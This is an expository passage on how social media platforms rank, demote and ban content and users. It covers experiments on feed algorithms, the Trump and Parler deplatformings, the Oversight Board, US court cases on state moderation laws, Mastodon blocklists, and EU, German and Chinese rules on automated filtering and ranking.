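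Operators also demote whole categories of sources. After the US election of November 2020, Facebook made authoritative news outlets more prominent and sites such as Occupy Democrats on the left and Breitbart on the right less visible. An executive said the company had never planned to make this permanent, MakeUseOf reported. It was one of 63 emergency changes to the feed, which staff called "break-glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimate in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent in the following months. Facebook has never published the exact effects and timing of most of the changes, so a publisher whose audience shrank that winter could not tell whether it had fallen under a rule or readers had lost interest after the election. News in general also became less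 visible on Facebook between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, counts a loss of reach as shadow banning only if the operator intended it. An author who sees only a falling number of views can't know whether that was the case. The DSA later gave users in the European Union a right to an explanation when an operator demotes their posts.

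### What Twitter's feed favoured

The weights in a formula can help one group more than another even if nobody intended it. Twitter's staff had an unusually good control group for testing this in politics. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left out a random 1 percent of users, who still saw the newest posts first from the accounts they followed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, to a random sample of users on the ranked feed.

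"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" compared how many people with ranked and chronological timelines saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. An amplification of 100 percent means that ranking doubled a party's reach. Ranking extended the reach of all the major parties, in some cases by more than 200 percent. In six of the seven countries, it helped the main party of the right more than the main party of the left, while Germany showed no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In Britain, the figures were 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour.

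Yet individual right-wing politicians gained no more on average than left-wing ones. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each reader once, so politicians who reach different readers add more to it than politicians who all reach the same ones. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which contradicts the common belief that ranking favours extremes.

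Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the right gained more, but suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. Their control group was not fully isolated, because its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared. They think this made their figures too low, if anything. They measured what people saw but did not test whether it changed their minds.

### Does ranking change what people believe?

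The largest attempt to find out took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics designed experiments with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, and the company could not block the results. For three months they changed the feeds of consenting users, whom they surveyed before and after the vote. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Guess and colleagues also removed reshared posts in a separate experiment. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics, in an experiment with 23,377 people. The most recent result comes from Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy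 sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, who cut material from sources that repeatedly published misinformation.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what participants saw on Facebook | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Political content up 15 percent, untrustworthy sources up 69 percent, uncivil posts down 43 percent | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 31 percent | None detected, though participants knew less about the news |
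| Fewer like-minded sources | Their share of the feed down from 54 to 36 percent | None detected |
| Fewer untrustworthy sources | About 70 percent less from them | None detected |

Ranking affected how much time people spent on the platforms. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). But the two groups gave similar survey answers, and affective polarization, the dislike between members of the two parties, was unchanged.

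Facebook introduced its 63 emergency changes in the middle of the experiment, so the ranked feed that served as the control was briefly cleaner than usual. Guess and colleagues reported that it carried about 41 percent less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed, but Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that difference. This objection weakens any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It affects the finding about beliefs less, although the emergency changes could have influenced that too.

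The participants were also unusual. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that only 1.3 percent of the people who saw the invitation to the reshare experiment agreed to take part. People with chronological feeds also still read posts that their friends had found in ranked feeds and shared.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) raised the more basic problem that removing a ranked feed is a poor way to test how it affected people who had used it for years. Working without X's help in the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could observe the effects of switching the ranked feed on as well as off.

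Switching off the ranked feed changed no political attitudes, as on Facebook, but switching it on changed some. Roughly 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed. Of those moved to the ranked feed, 25 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Those who were moved also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime and had a more negative view of Ukraine's president. Their feelings towards the two parties did not change.

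Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for why much of the ranking's effect remains after it is switched off. X's ranking showed people more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. Users then followed some of the conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in their chronological feeds. One weakness is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the surveys did not capture. Another is that the effects seem to come from Republicans and independents.

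Other researchers left the platform's ranking on and changed the order themselves. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed and reordered it before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. This threshold is like Plaza's, and a third of the political posts met it. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed hostile posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added them for others.

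People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the US. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, but these effects had faded by the final survey. Reposts, likes and time on X did not change significantly.

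The longest of these experiments ran for six months across the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion and lowered insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, and reduced a wider index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations.

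That effect is small, and part of it arose because participants felt cooler towards their own side. Only three of the ten preregistered outcomes changed significantly, and one of these was that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. News knowledge did not improve, even for those who got extra news. On the other hand, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X, so a gentler ranking does not necessarily drive users away.

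These studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their experiment could easily have missed the effect Stray and colleagues found, which was less than a quarter of that size. The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed slightly changes the whole mix of posts, showing fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, whereas Piccardi's extension removed nine tenths of a single kind of post. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of the company's own ranking on hostility between parties, while Piccardi and colleagues found that deliberately reordering posts could change it.

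Researchers still disagree about lasting effects. Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes the day after a week-long treatment. Stray and colleagues think six months is long enough for people to settle into a new feed, but only 3,739 people answered the last survey. Most of the experiments took place in the United States in an election year, when opinions may be hardest to change.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, while the people who wrote the posts were still writing for the operator's usual formula. When an operator changes its weights, the change affects writers too. BuzzFeed, for example, had built its business on posts that would spread on Facebook, and after 2018 it had a commercial reason to produce whatever drew the most comments. An experiment that leaves out this incentive will probably understate the effects of ranking, and only the operator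 can run one that includes it.

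## 2018 to 2026: bans from platforms, and who may order or forbid them

A banned user loses her account, whereas a demoted user keeps it but loses readers. If a company that the platform depends on bans the platform, all its users are shut out at once.

### What each company can switch off

Suppose Plaza closes the reporter's account for linking to Lantern. Its servers now reject every post she tries to send. She can register again with another email address, so operators also compare new users' phone numbers, devices and network addresses with those of banned users. If Plaza recognises her, she can still join Lantern, but her followers remain on Plaza.

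Lantern in turn relies on companies that can refuse to serve it.

| Who imposes the ban | What it switches off | Who feels it | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | One person's login or ability to post | That person | A new account, or another platform |
| Payment company | Card payments to the service | The service, which loses subscriptions and donations | Another processor, unless the card networks object too |
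| App store | Downloads and updates of the app | New users first, then everyone as the old version fails | The website, or on Android phones a download from elsewhere |
| Hosting company | The servers that store and deliver everything | All users at once | Another host, once the operator has moved its data |

Exclusion lower in the table is harder to escape because everything above it stops working too. It is also blunter. A hosting company rents out machines and doesn't manage the accounts on them, so it usually can't remove one of Lantern's users and can only leave Lantern running or switch it off. How hard exclusion is to escape also depends on the number of alternatives. Many firms rent out servers, while in most countries iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple.

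### Trump and Parler, January 2021

On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes of an election that President Donald Trump had lost. The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension* gives a timeline of Facebook's response. At 16:21 Trump posted a video in which he repeated his claim that the election had been stolen, told people to go home and said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it after 80 minutes. At 18:07 he posted a statement about "great patriots". Facebook removed that after eight minutes and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely", for at least the two weeks until the transfer of power.

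Twitter permanently suspended Trump on 8 January, when he had about 88 million followers, and took down his whole account, including its archive. When he posted from the government's @POTUS account that evening, Twitter deleted those posts too. Facebook, by contrast, left his page up for anyone to read, with no notice that he could no longer post on it.

Many of his supporters were already on Parler, a network that removed much less content. Google dropped Parler's app from its store on 8 January, and Apple did so the next day, after giving the company 24 hours to produce a moderation plan. Amazon, which hosted Parler, cut off its service on the night of 10 January. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not remove such material reliably. Parler sued, and on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting it.

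Losing its host took Parler offline for every user, including those who had posted nothing objectionable. Parler overcame this ban sooner than the app-store bans, returning to the web with another host in about five weeks. Apple let it back into its store after four months, and only once Parler had agreed to hide from iPhone users any posts that its own software labelled as hate. Google readmitted it in September 2022, though Android users could meanwhile install the app from Parler's website. Apple's condition shows that a company that only distributes an app can set rules for the content it shows. Apple had no contract with the people whose posts disappeared from iPhones, and they had no way to appeal to it.

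### A penalty that was not in the rules

Facebook set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, in 2020 to review its hardest decisions. Writing for the company in *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board*, Clegg (2021) said that nobody at Facebook, including its chief executive, could overrule the Board. That applies only to rulings on individual cases. Facebook must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but need not follow them.

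In May 2021 the Board upheld the suspension but condemned its length. It applied a test from international human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to have a clear and accessible rule, a legitimate aim, and no more severity than the aim requires. The rule forbade praise for people engaged in violence. The Board criticized its wording but had no doubt that it applied to Trump's posts, because he had praised the rioters while the riot was still going on. It accepted preventing violence as a legitimate aim. It also found that blocking him on both days was necessary, given the political tension, his office, his 35 million Facebook followers, and the fact that rioters were inside the building as he posted.

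The penalty failed the first part of the test. Facebook's published penalties were removing a post, suspending an account for a fixed period, or disabling it permanently, and did not include an "indefinite" suspension. Facebook named no conditions for ending it and could cite no earlier case of an indefinite suspension. Its software evidently let staff block a page without entering an end date, although its written rules did not provide for this. The Board refused to choose a penalty for Facebook, saying the company was trying to avoid its responsibilities, and gave it six months to set one based on its rules.

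Trump's representatives argued that the posts had called for peace and that Facebook had invented a rule about peaceful transfers of power after the event. The Board rejected the first argument and came close to accepting the second, but only about the penalty. It also considered that Facebook had removed five earlier posts from his page without restricting the account, and that it gave certain prominent accounts an extra internal review before acting against them. The Board did not find that this had favoured Trump, but said the secrecy made people suspect political or commercial motives.

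The Board could not confirm or rule out that suspicion, because Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included whether Facebook's ranking had amplified Trump's posts and whether politicians had contacted the company about suspending him. The Board therefore couldn't judge whether showing the posts to fewer people, earlier, would have made a ban unnecessary. Clegg (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, welcomed the finding that the suspension had been justified.

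A court with power over Facebook could have compelled those answers. The Board's authority came from a promise by Facebook, which also funded it through a trust. The Board still acted as a court does when an official imposes a punishment that no law provides for, and Facebook complied. In June 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest, and said it would ask experts whether the danger had passed before letting him back.

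### Reinstatement and settlements

| Platform | Ban | Return | Settlement with Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, later X | 8 January 2021 | November 2022 | About $10 million, February 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 6 and 7 January 2021 | February 2023 | $25 million, January 2025 |
| YouTube | 12 January 2021 | March 2023 | $24.5 million, September 2025 |

Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, reinstated Trump under the procedure it had written for the Board. At Twitter, Elon Musk asked users to vote on whether to reinstate him. About 15 million votes came in, 51.8 percent of them in favor, and Musk restored the account within a day. The poll was more open than a meeting of managers, but its result depended on who happened to be following Musk that weekend, not on any rule Trump had broken or might break again.

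Trump had sued all three companies in 2021, arguing that they had acted for the government in censoring him. In May 2022 a federal judge dismissed the case against Twitter because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech binds the government, not private firms. The companies settled only after Trump had won the 2024 election. Meta paid $25 million, of which $22 million went towards his presidential library, and YouTube's payment included $22 million for a ballroom at the White House. Meta and YouTube admitted no wrongdoing. The payments, nearly $60 million altogether, are weak evidence about whether the bans were lawful. By 2025 Trump led a government that was suing Meta and Google over competition and could do much more to hurt either business, so settling a weak claim may have cost them less than fighting it.

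### What bans achieve

In June 2015 Reddit, a site made up of discussion groups that users run themselves, closed several groups for harassment, and more later that summer. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two of them, r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown, in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). From more than 100 million posts and comments they built lists of the hateful terms typical of each group. They counted those terms in the members' posts elsewhere on Reddit before and after the ban, and compared the members with similar users whose groups stayed open. More members than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of the terms by at least 80 percent, and the groups they moved to did not become more hateful.

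Counting words misses people who switch to new code words. The researchers also had data only from Reddit, and they acknowledged that it might have pushed its worst users onto other sites.

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol riot, many of them devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) tracked more than 500,000 active American users through that winter. Links to untrustworthy sites dropped, both because the banned accounts were gone and because people who had followed them shared fewer such links. Many other users who had spread misinformation left voluntarily. But the riot, the change of president and the bans came within two weeks of one another, so the study could not determine how much of the drop the bans had caused.

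*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) used panels that record which sites people visit to study where Parler's users went when it was offline for weeks. Compared with similar people, active Parler users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit other fringe networks on a given day on their computers, and 15.9 points more likely on their phones. Their total activity on fringe sites did not fall, because Gab and Rumble gained the activity that Parler lost.

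Banning individuals seems to do more to reduce overall attention. In a separate study of 165 bans affecting 101 well-known influencers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that after a year the bans had reduced Google searches for them by 63 percent and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43 percent. An influencer needs casual viewers, who won't install a new app to find him, whereas Parler's users had already chosen one fringe network and needed only a few minutes to join another. An operator that wants a calmer site can therefore expect a ban to work, but a government that hopes to reduce extremism in general has much less reason to rely on one.

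### Florida and Texas try to forbid bans

Republicans in Florida responded to Trump's suspension from social media by passing a law against such suspensions in 2021, according to WUSF (2025), a public radio station. Texas passed a similar law, also in 2021.

| | Florida, 2021 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Over $100 million in yearly revenue or 100 million monthly users | Over 50 million monthly users |
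| Main prohibition | Banning political candidates, or lowering posts by or about them | Removing, demoting or banning because of a viewpoint |
| Duty to explain | A "thorough rationale" within seven days | A reason when a post is removed, and an appeal decided within 14 days |

ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law* reports a fine of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate and an exemption for companies that owned theme parks. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued in both Florida and Texas. The federal appeals court for Florida held that an operator exercises editorial judgement when it removes a post, and thought that having to explain millions of decisions a day would discourage moderation. The federal appeals court for Texas held that moderation is "not speech" and that operators could expand the complaints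 systems they already had.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set aside both rulings because nobody had worked out what the laws covered. The associations had challenged each law as a whole instead of one use of it, so they had to show that its unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The laws might apply to Gmail's spam filter, customer reviews on the marketplace Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo, and a duty to carry messages might be harmless in some of those places.

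Four other justices joined the whole of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which also told the lower courts how to treat the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Kagan relied on older cases in which the state could not force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply, or the organisers of a parade to admit a group whose message they rejected. The state could make a shopping mall tolerate people handing out leaflets, because the mall was not expressing anything of its own. Kagan likened the feeds to the newspaper and the parade because operators choose and order posts under written standards, even though they accept nearly everything. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but she held that a state may not interfere with private speech to improve the balance of opinion. Search companies had been comparing themselves to editors in this way since 2012.

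In the opinion, Kagan expressly set aside feeds whose software responds only to how each user behaves, without any content standards. She also set aside the part of the Texas law that protects people as distinct from posts. That part, the most relevant to outright bans, forbids operators to act against a user because of his views, even if he expressed them elsewhere. The justices therefore said far more about moderating posts than about banning users such as Trump. Goldman (2024), a law professor writing in the Cato Institute's review of the court's term, predicted that a final answer was years away.

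In August 2025, the associations CCIA (2025) and NetChoice were still litigating whether the Texas law fails as a whole. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida sent the Florida case to trial in its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Robert Hinkle had scheduled the trial for 8 September, according to *Tech law fight continues into 2026* (Washington County News).

Hinkle's order examines how the software works in more detail than *Moody* does. Florida argued that algorithms make the choices in a feed, so there is no human speech to protect. Hinkle answered that people adopt the standards, write the algorithms that apply them and keep a great deal off the platform. He therefore treated a feed that mixes human standards with prediction as protected. But he said that a platform whose main activity is showing people whatever keeps them watching might have to accept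 regulation that a newspaper would not. On that view, an operator that hands more of its ranking to a model trained on user reactions, as X has, may weaken its defence.

Florida's legislators wrote two provisions without considering what platform software does. One forbids operators to place posts by or about candidates "ahead of, below" or more or less prominently than others. Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible", because any list puts some posts above others. Florida's lawyers said the provision required chronological order, which its text does not mention. The other provision requires operators to apply their standards consistently. Hinkle found it probably too vague. He also said Florida's own theory undermined it, since a decision made entirely by a program written in advance could hardly be called inconsistent.

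*Moody* has also helped states. In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) cited it when lifting an order blocking a Mississippi social media law, because the trial judge had not examined enough of the law's uses. Missouri's attorney general cited *Moody* in support of a rule that would make operators let users choose outside moderators. Techdirt's *moody v. netchoice* called this a complete misreading of the decision.

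### When the state wants someone out

A state can sometimes order an operator to ban people, even when it may not stop the operator from banning them. In 2024 Florida passed a second law, which bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. In October 2026 an appeals court voted 3–0 to let the state enforce it, as White (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*. The judges distinguished it from laws about content because it applies to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with an addictive feature, whatever anyone posts there. The same month the court allowed Georgia to enforce its law on age checks, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. To obey such laws, an operator has to find out how old its users are, a task that Lessig had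 hoped in 1999 to leave to a browser setting.

Telling operators what to filter is harder. *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a divided Fifth Circuit held that Texas could not make operators monitor and filter what minors see. Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields operators from most liability for what users post, overrides the requirement.

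In 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owned. The law forbade app stores to distribute or update the app, and hosting companies to serve it, unless ByteDance sold the American business. It did not restrict users' accounts. The penalty could reach $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline the next evening and came back within a day, after Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google, which were liable for the penalties, kept the app out of their stores until mid-February.

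Congress had to vote on that ban, and ByteDance could challenge it, but officials can also get something removed by asking the operator. The Supreme Court heard two cases about such requests in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo* it held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. In *Murthy v. Missouri* a majority held that users who said the Biden administration had pressed platforms to delete their posts about Covid-19 and elections lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the operators' own policies, had caused the removals. Users can seldom show this because they see only the operator's notice.

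ICEBlock was an iPhone app on which people reported nearby sightings of immigration officers. In September 2025 a gunman attacked an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps of this kind. Apple removed ICEBlock from its store on 2 October. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding" the removal and that Apple had complied. Apple told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that information from law enforcement showed the app could be used to harm officers and so broke its guidelines on objectionable content.

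The government's supporters can argue that officials may legitimately warn a company about a danger, and that Apple applied an existing rule. But Apple had approved the app under the same rule months earlier, and the demand came from Bondi, whose department was suing Apple for monopoly. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. No court had ordered the removal. Because the app had no Android version, Apple's decision closed it to all new users, though people who had already installed it kept it. If Bondi had not taken credit on television, Aaron would have had little more evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. In the Trump case, the Oversight Board had urged Facebook to resist governments that want their opponents silenced.

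### Blocking without an operator

No company could have removed Trump from all of Mastodon, because no company runs it. Mastodon is free software with which anyone can set up a server, make its rules and exchange posts with thousands of other servers. When the far-right network Gab adopted the software in 2019, Mastodon's developers could not stop it. Most administrators set their servers to refuse messages from Gab's, and Gab's users were soon exchanging posts mainly with one another.

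Such a block affects everyone on a server, as Amazon's decision affected everyone on Parler, so a well-behaved user loses contact with people elsewhere because of what others on her server did. Unlike Parler's users, she can move to another server and take her followers with her. Administrators can also choose a milder setting that only limits how widely a server's posts are seen.

Administrators don't have time to inspect thousands of servers, so they copy each other's blocklists. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines five widely shared lists and draws on interviews with twelve people, nearly all of whom run or moderate servers. One list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server if at least 15 of 27 chosen sources block it, but its compiler does not name the sources. Another requires 51 percent of its sources to agree,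 followed by a manual check. The program FediCheck can apply a list to an administrator's server automatically. A small group of compilers thus does part of what an operator does elsewhere, much as the people behind the shared terrorism database do for the large platforms.

Administrators can reject a list or overrule an entry, and this, more than openness, is the main difference from a platform. Of the 1,807 servers with at least ten active users that Zhang and colleagues checked, 364 published whom they block and 169 gave any reasons. Some of the others may block nobody, but users of most servers have no public list to consult. Among servers with more than 1,000 users, 45 percent published a list, compared with 14 percent of the smallest. Spam was the most common reason, cited by 70 percent of the servers that gave any. Almost a quarter blocked servers connected with Facebook or Meta, which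 has more to do with who owns a service than with what its users post.

The compilers of two lists admit to a bias towards English-language sources or richer countries. One moderator feared that hostile users could get a harmless server listed by reporting it in large numbers, as happens to gay and transgender users on the big platforms. Two others wanted to block mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, because they thought its moderation was poor. Blocking it would have cut their own members off from many people. A large server's size therefore protects it from being banned, just as a large platform's size makes its bans hard to escape.

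## 2019 to 2026: laws written to be carried out by software

In 2016 De Filippi and Hassan expected lawmakers to begin drafting rules as software. If they have, recent statutes should replace words like "fair" or "reasonable" with conditions that a program can check without help, such as a date, a length or a percentage. Since then, the European Union has legislated on upload filters, China on recommendation algorithms, and the United States on the ownership of a single ranking model, but most of these laws are as open-ended as older statutes.

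### Article 17 and the filter it never mentions

When YouTube built Content ID, American law required it only to remove infringing videos after a complaint. The EU's 2019 copyright directive goes much further. Under its Article 17, *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, an operator that shows its users' uploads to the public is itself using the works in them and needs the owners' permission. An operator without permission is liable for the infringement unless it can demonstrate that it did three things:

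- It made its best efforts to get a licence.
- It made its best efforts to keep out the specific works that owners had identified to it.
- It removed a work promptly after a well-founded notice, and made its best efforts to stop anyone from uploading it again.

Article 17 does not mention filters. It requires "best efforts" that meet "high industry standards of professional diligence". It also forbids operators and owners from cooperating in a way that keeps lawful uploads offline, including quotations and parodies, and it rules out any general duty to monitor. An engineer building software from this text would have to keep infringing clips out and let lawful ones in, with no threshold for either.

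Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to strike down the filtering duties, arguing that they restrict free expression. The EU's institutions replied that they had ordered no such restriction. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the judges sided with Poland on this point. An operator can keep a listed work off its service only by checking uploads before they appear, and a large operator can do that only with software. At the hearing, neither the institutions nor the governments supporting them could name another method. The judges therefore held the legislature responsible for the filters, even though operators could choose their own measures.

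The judges nonetheless upheld Article 17. Poland had complained that the vague wording gave operators carte blanche. The judges answered that techniques change, and that operators should be free to pick measures that suit their means. They also noted that operators need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out, but must succeed in keeping lawful uploads available. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is therefore incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also can't require an operator to block an upload if the operator would have to make its own legal assessment to tell whether it was unlawful.

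Software can detect twenty seconds of a film in a critic's review, but it can't judge whether the critic is allowed to use them. Under the judges' reasoning, an operator may block a copy of the whole film but should leave the review alone. The court did not explain how any filter could make that distinction. EFF doubted that operators would leave such reviews up, because the legal risk would push them to use error-prone filters whatever the court said about safeguards. The incentives support EFF's view, since a studio can claim damages for a film that slips through, while a critic whose review disappears can usually only complain and wait.

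### Fifteen seconds, 160 characters, 125 kilobytes

Almost a year before the ruling, Germany's parliament had passed the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), an act on operators' liability for copyright. The act creates a category of "presumably permitted uses", which automated systems must leave online until a person has decided a complaint about them. An upload belongs to this category if it contains less than half of someone else's work, combines that part with other content, and is either a minor use or marked by the uploader as legally permitted.

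The act defines "minor" as up to 15 seconds of a film, 15 seconds of a soundtrack, 160 characters of a text, or 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic. The limits apply to each work separately, and only if the uploader has no commercial purpose or earns only an insignificant amount. Pictures are exempt from the one-half condition because half a photograph is rarely useful.

Here is how the conditions would treat some uploads by people who earn nothing from them:

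| Upload | Under half of the work? | Combined with other content? | Minor or marked? | Presumed lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with 20 seconds of a two-hour film, not marked | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same review, marked as a quotation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 seconds of the film and nothing else | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Joke video with 14 seconds of a 25-second advertisement | No | Yes | Yes | No |
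| Post that quotes the whole of a 150-character poem | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 120-kilobyte photograph with a caption added | Exempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Matching software can check nearly all of this, because it already measures how long a match lasts and which parts of an upload match nothing. The income condition is harder to check, though an operator at least knows what it pays the uploader.

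The critic in the first row can still get her review online. If the software is about to block it, the operator has to tell her that the studio wants it blocked, explain that she needs a legal ground, and let her mark the review as a quotation. Once she does, it goes up. If the studio's request arrives after she has published, the review stays online for 48 hours even if she hasn't marked it. The studio can then complain, and the operator has to have an impartial person decide within a week. Under Content ID, by contrast, the studio sets the minimum length and reviews its own claim twice.

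The act also changes the incentives that worried EFF. While a presumed use is online and a complaint is pending, the operator is not liable for that use under copyright law. Afterwards it owes damages only if it was at fault in handling the complaint, though the studio can still demand that the upload be removed. In exchange, the operator pays authors for presumed uses. A user who repeatedly marks uploads falsely loses the option to mark them, a person who claims someone else's work has to pay for the damage, and an association of users can sue an operator that keeps blocking lawful uploads.

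The bare 12-second clip in the table gets no protection, and software can block it automatically. CircleID's *New German Legislation Provides Copyright-Related Internet Platform Obligations* (2022) was therefore too generous in crediting the act with ensuring that upload filters block nothing automatically. The act also makes exceptions in favour of owners. If the owner asks, the presumption does not cover a live sports broadcast while it is running. A "trustworthy" owner can have a presumed use blocked at once if one of its staff has looked at it and declares that the presumption is wrong and that the upload seriously harms the work's earnings.

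The limits determine only what the software does until a person has reviewed the upload, not whether the upload is lawful. A 40-second quotation or parody may be lawful, and a 14-second clip may infringe. Suppose 1,000 uploads combine a film clip with the user's own material, and a judge who watched them all would find 700 lawful. Of the 600 clips no longer than 15 seconds, 500 are lawful, as are 200 of the 400 longer ones. Raising the limit to 30 seconds would cover another 150 clips, 90 of them lawful.

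| | 15-second limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uploads that appear at once | 500 | 590 |
| Infringing uploads that appear at once | 100 | 160 |
| Lawful uploads that the user must mark first | 200 | 110 |

Like Plaza's threshold for abuse, each limit prevents some mistakes by allowing others. But the German parliament set these limits in public, and anybody can look them up. A user can check a clip against the limit before uploading it, and a studio can't tighten the limit to suit itself.

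In return, these conditions ignore why a use is fair. A fifteen-second clip that gives away the end of a film can qualify for the presumption, but a sixteen-second parody cannot unless its maker marks it. The limit for pictures is cruder still, because it depends on file size. The same picture fails at 300 kilobytes and passes at 120, so a user who has been refused can compress it. Still, the German parliament did for quotation roughly what Florida would have had to do for "hardship". It chose conditions that a program can check, but it kept the open standard behind them and left the final decision to a person.

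### China: a ranking factor ordered by the state

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Four agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provisions cover social media feeds, trending lists and search results, as well as the software that dispatches food couriers and sets prices for shoppers.

Operators have to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", the Communist Party's terms for material that supports its line. They must show such material in the most visible places, including an app's first screen, its trending lists and its pop-up messages. The state has in effect ordered operators to raise the ranking scores of such posts, without specifying by how much or how software should recognise them. If Plaza operated in China, its engineers might put editors in charge of the first screen,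 train a classifier for "positive energy" and multiply the scores of matching posts by 1.5, a number they would have to guess. The vague wording helps the regulator, since operators that can't tell how much promotion is enough have a reason to do more.

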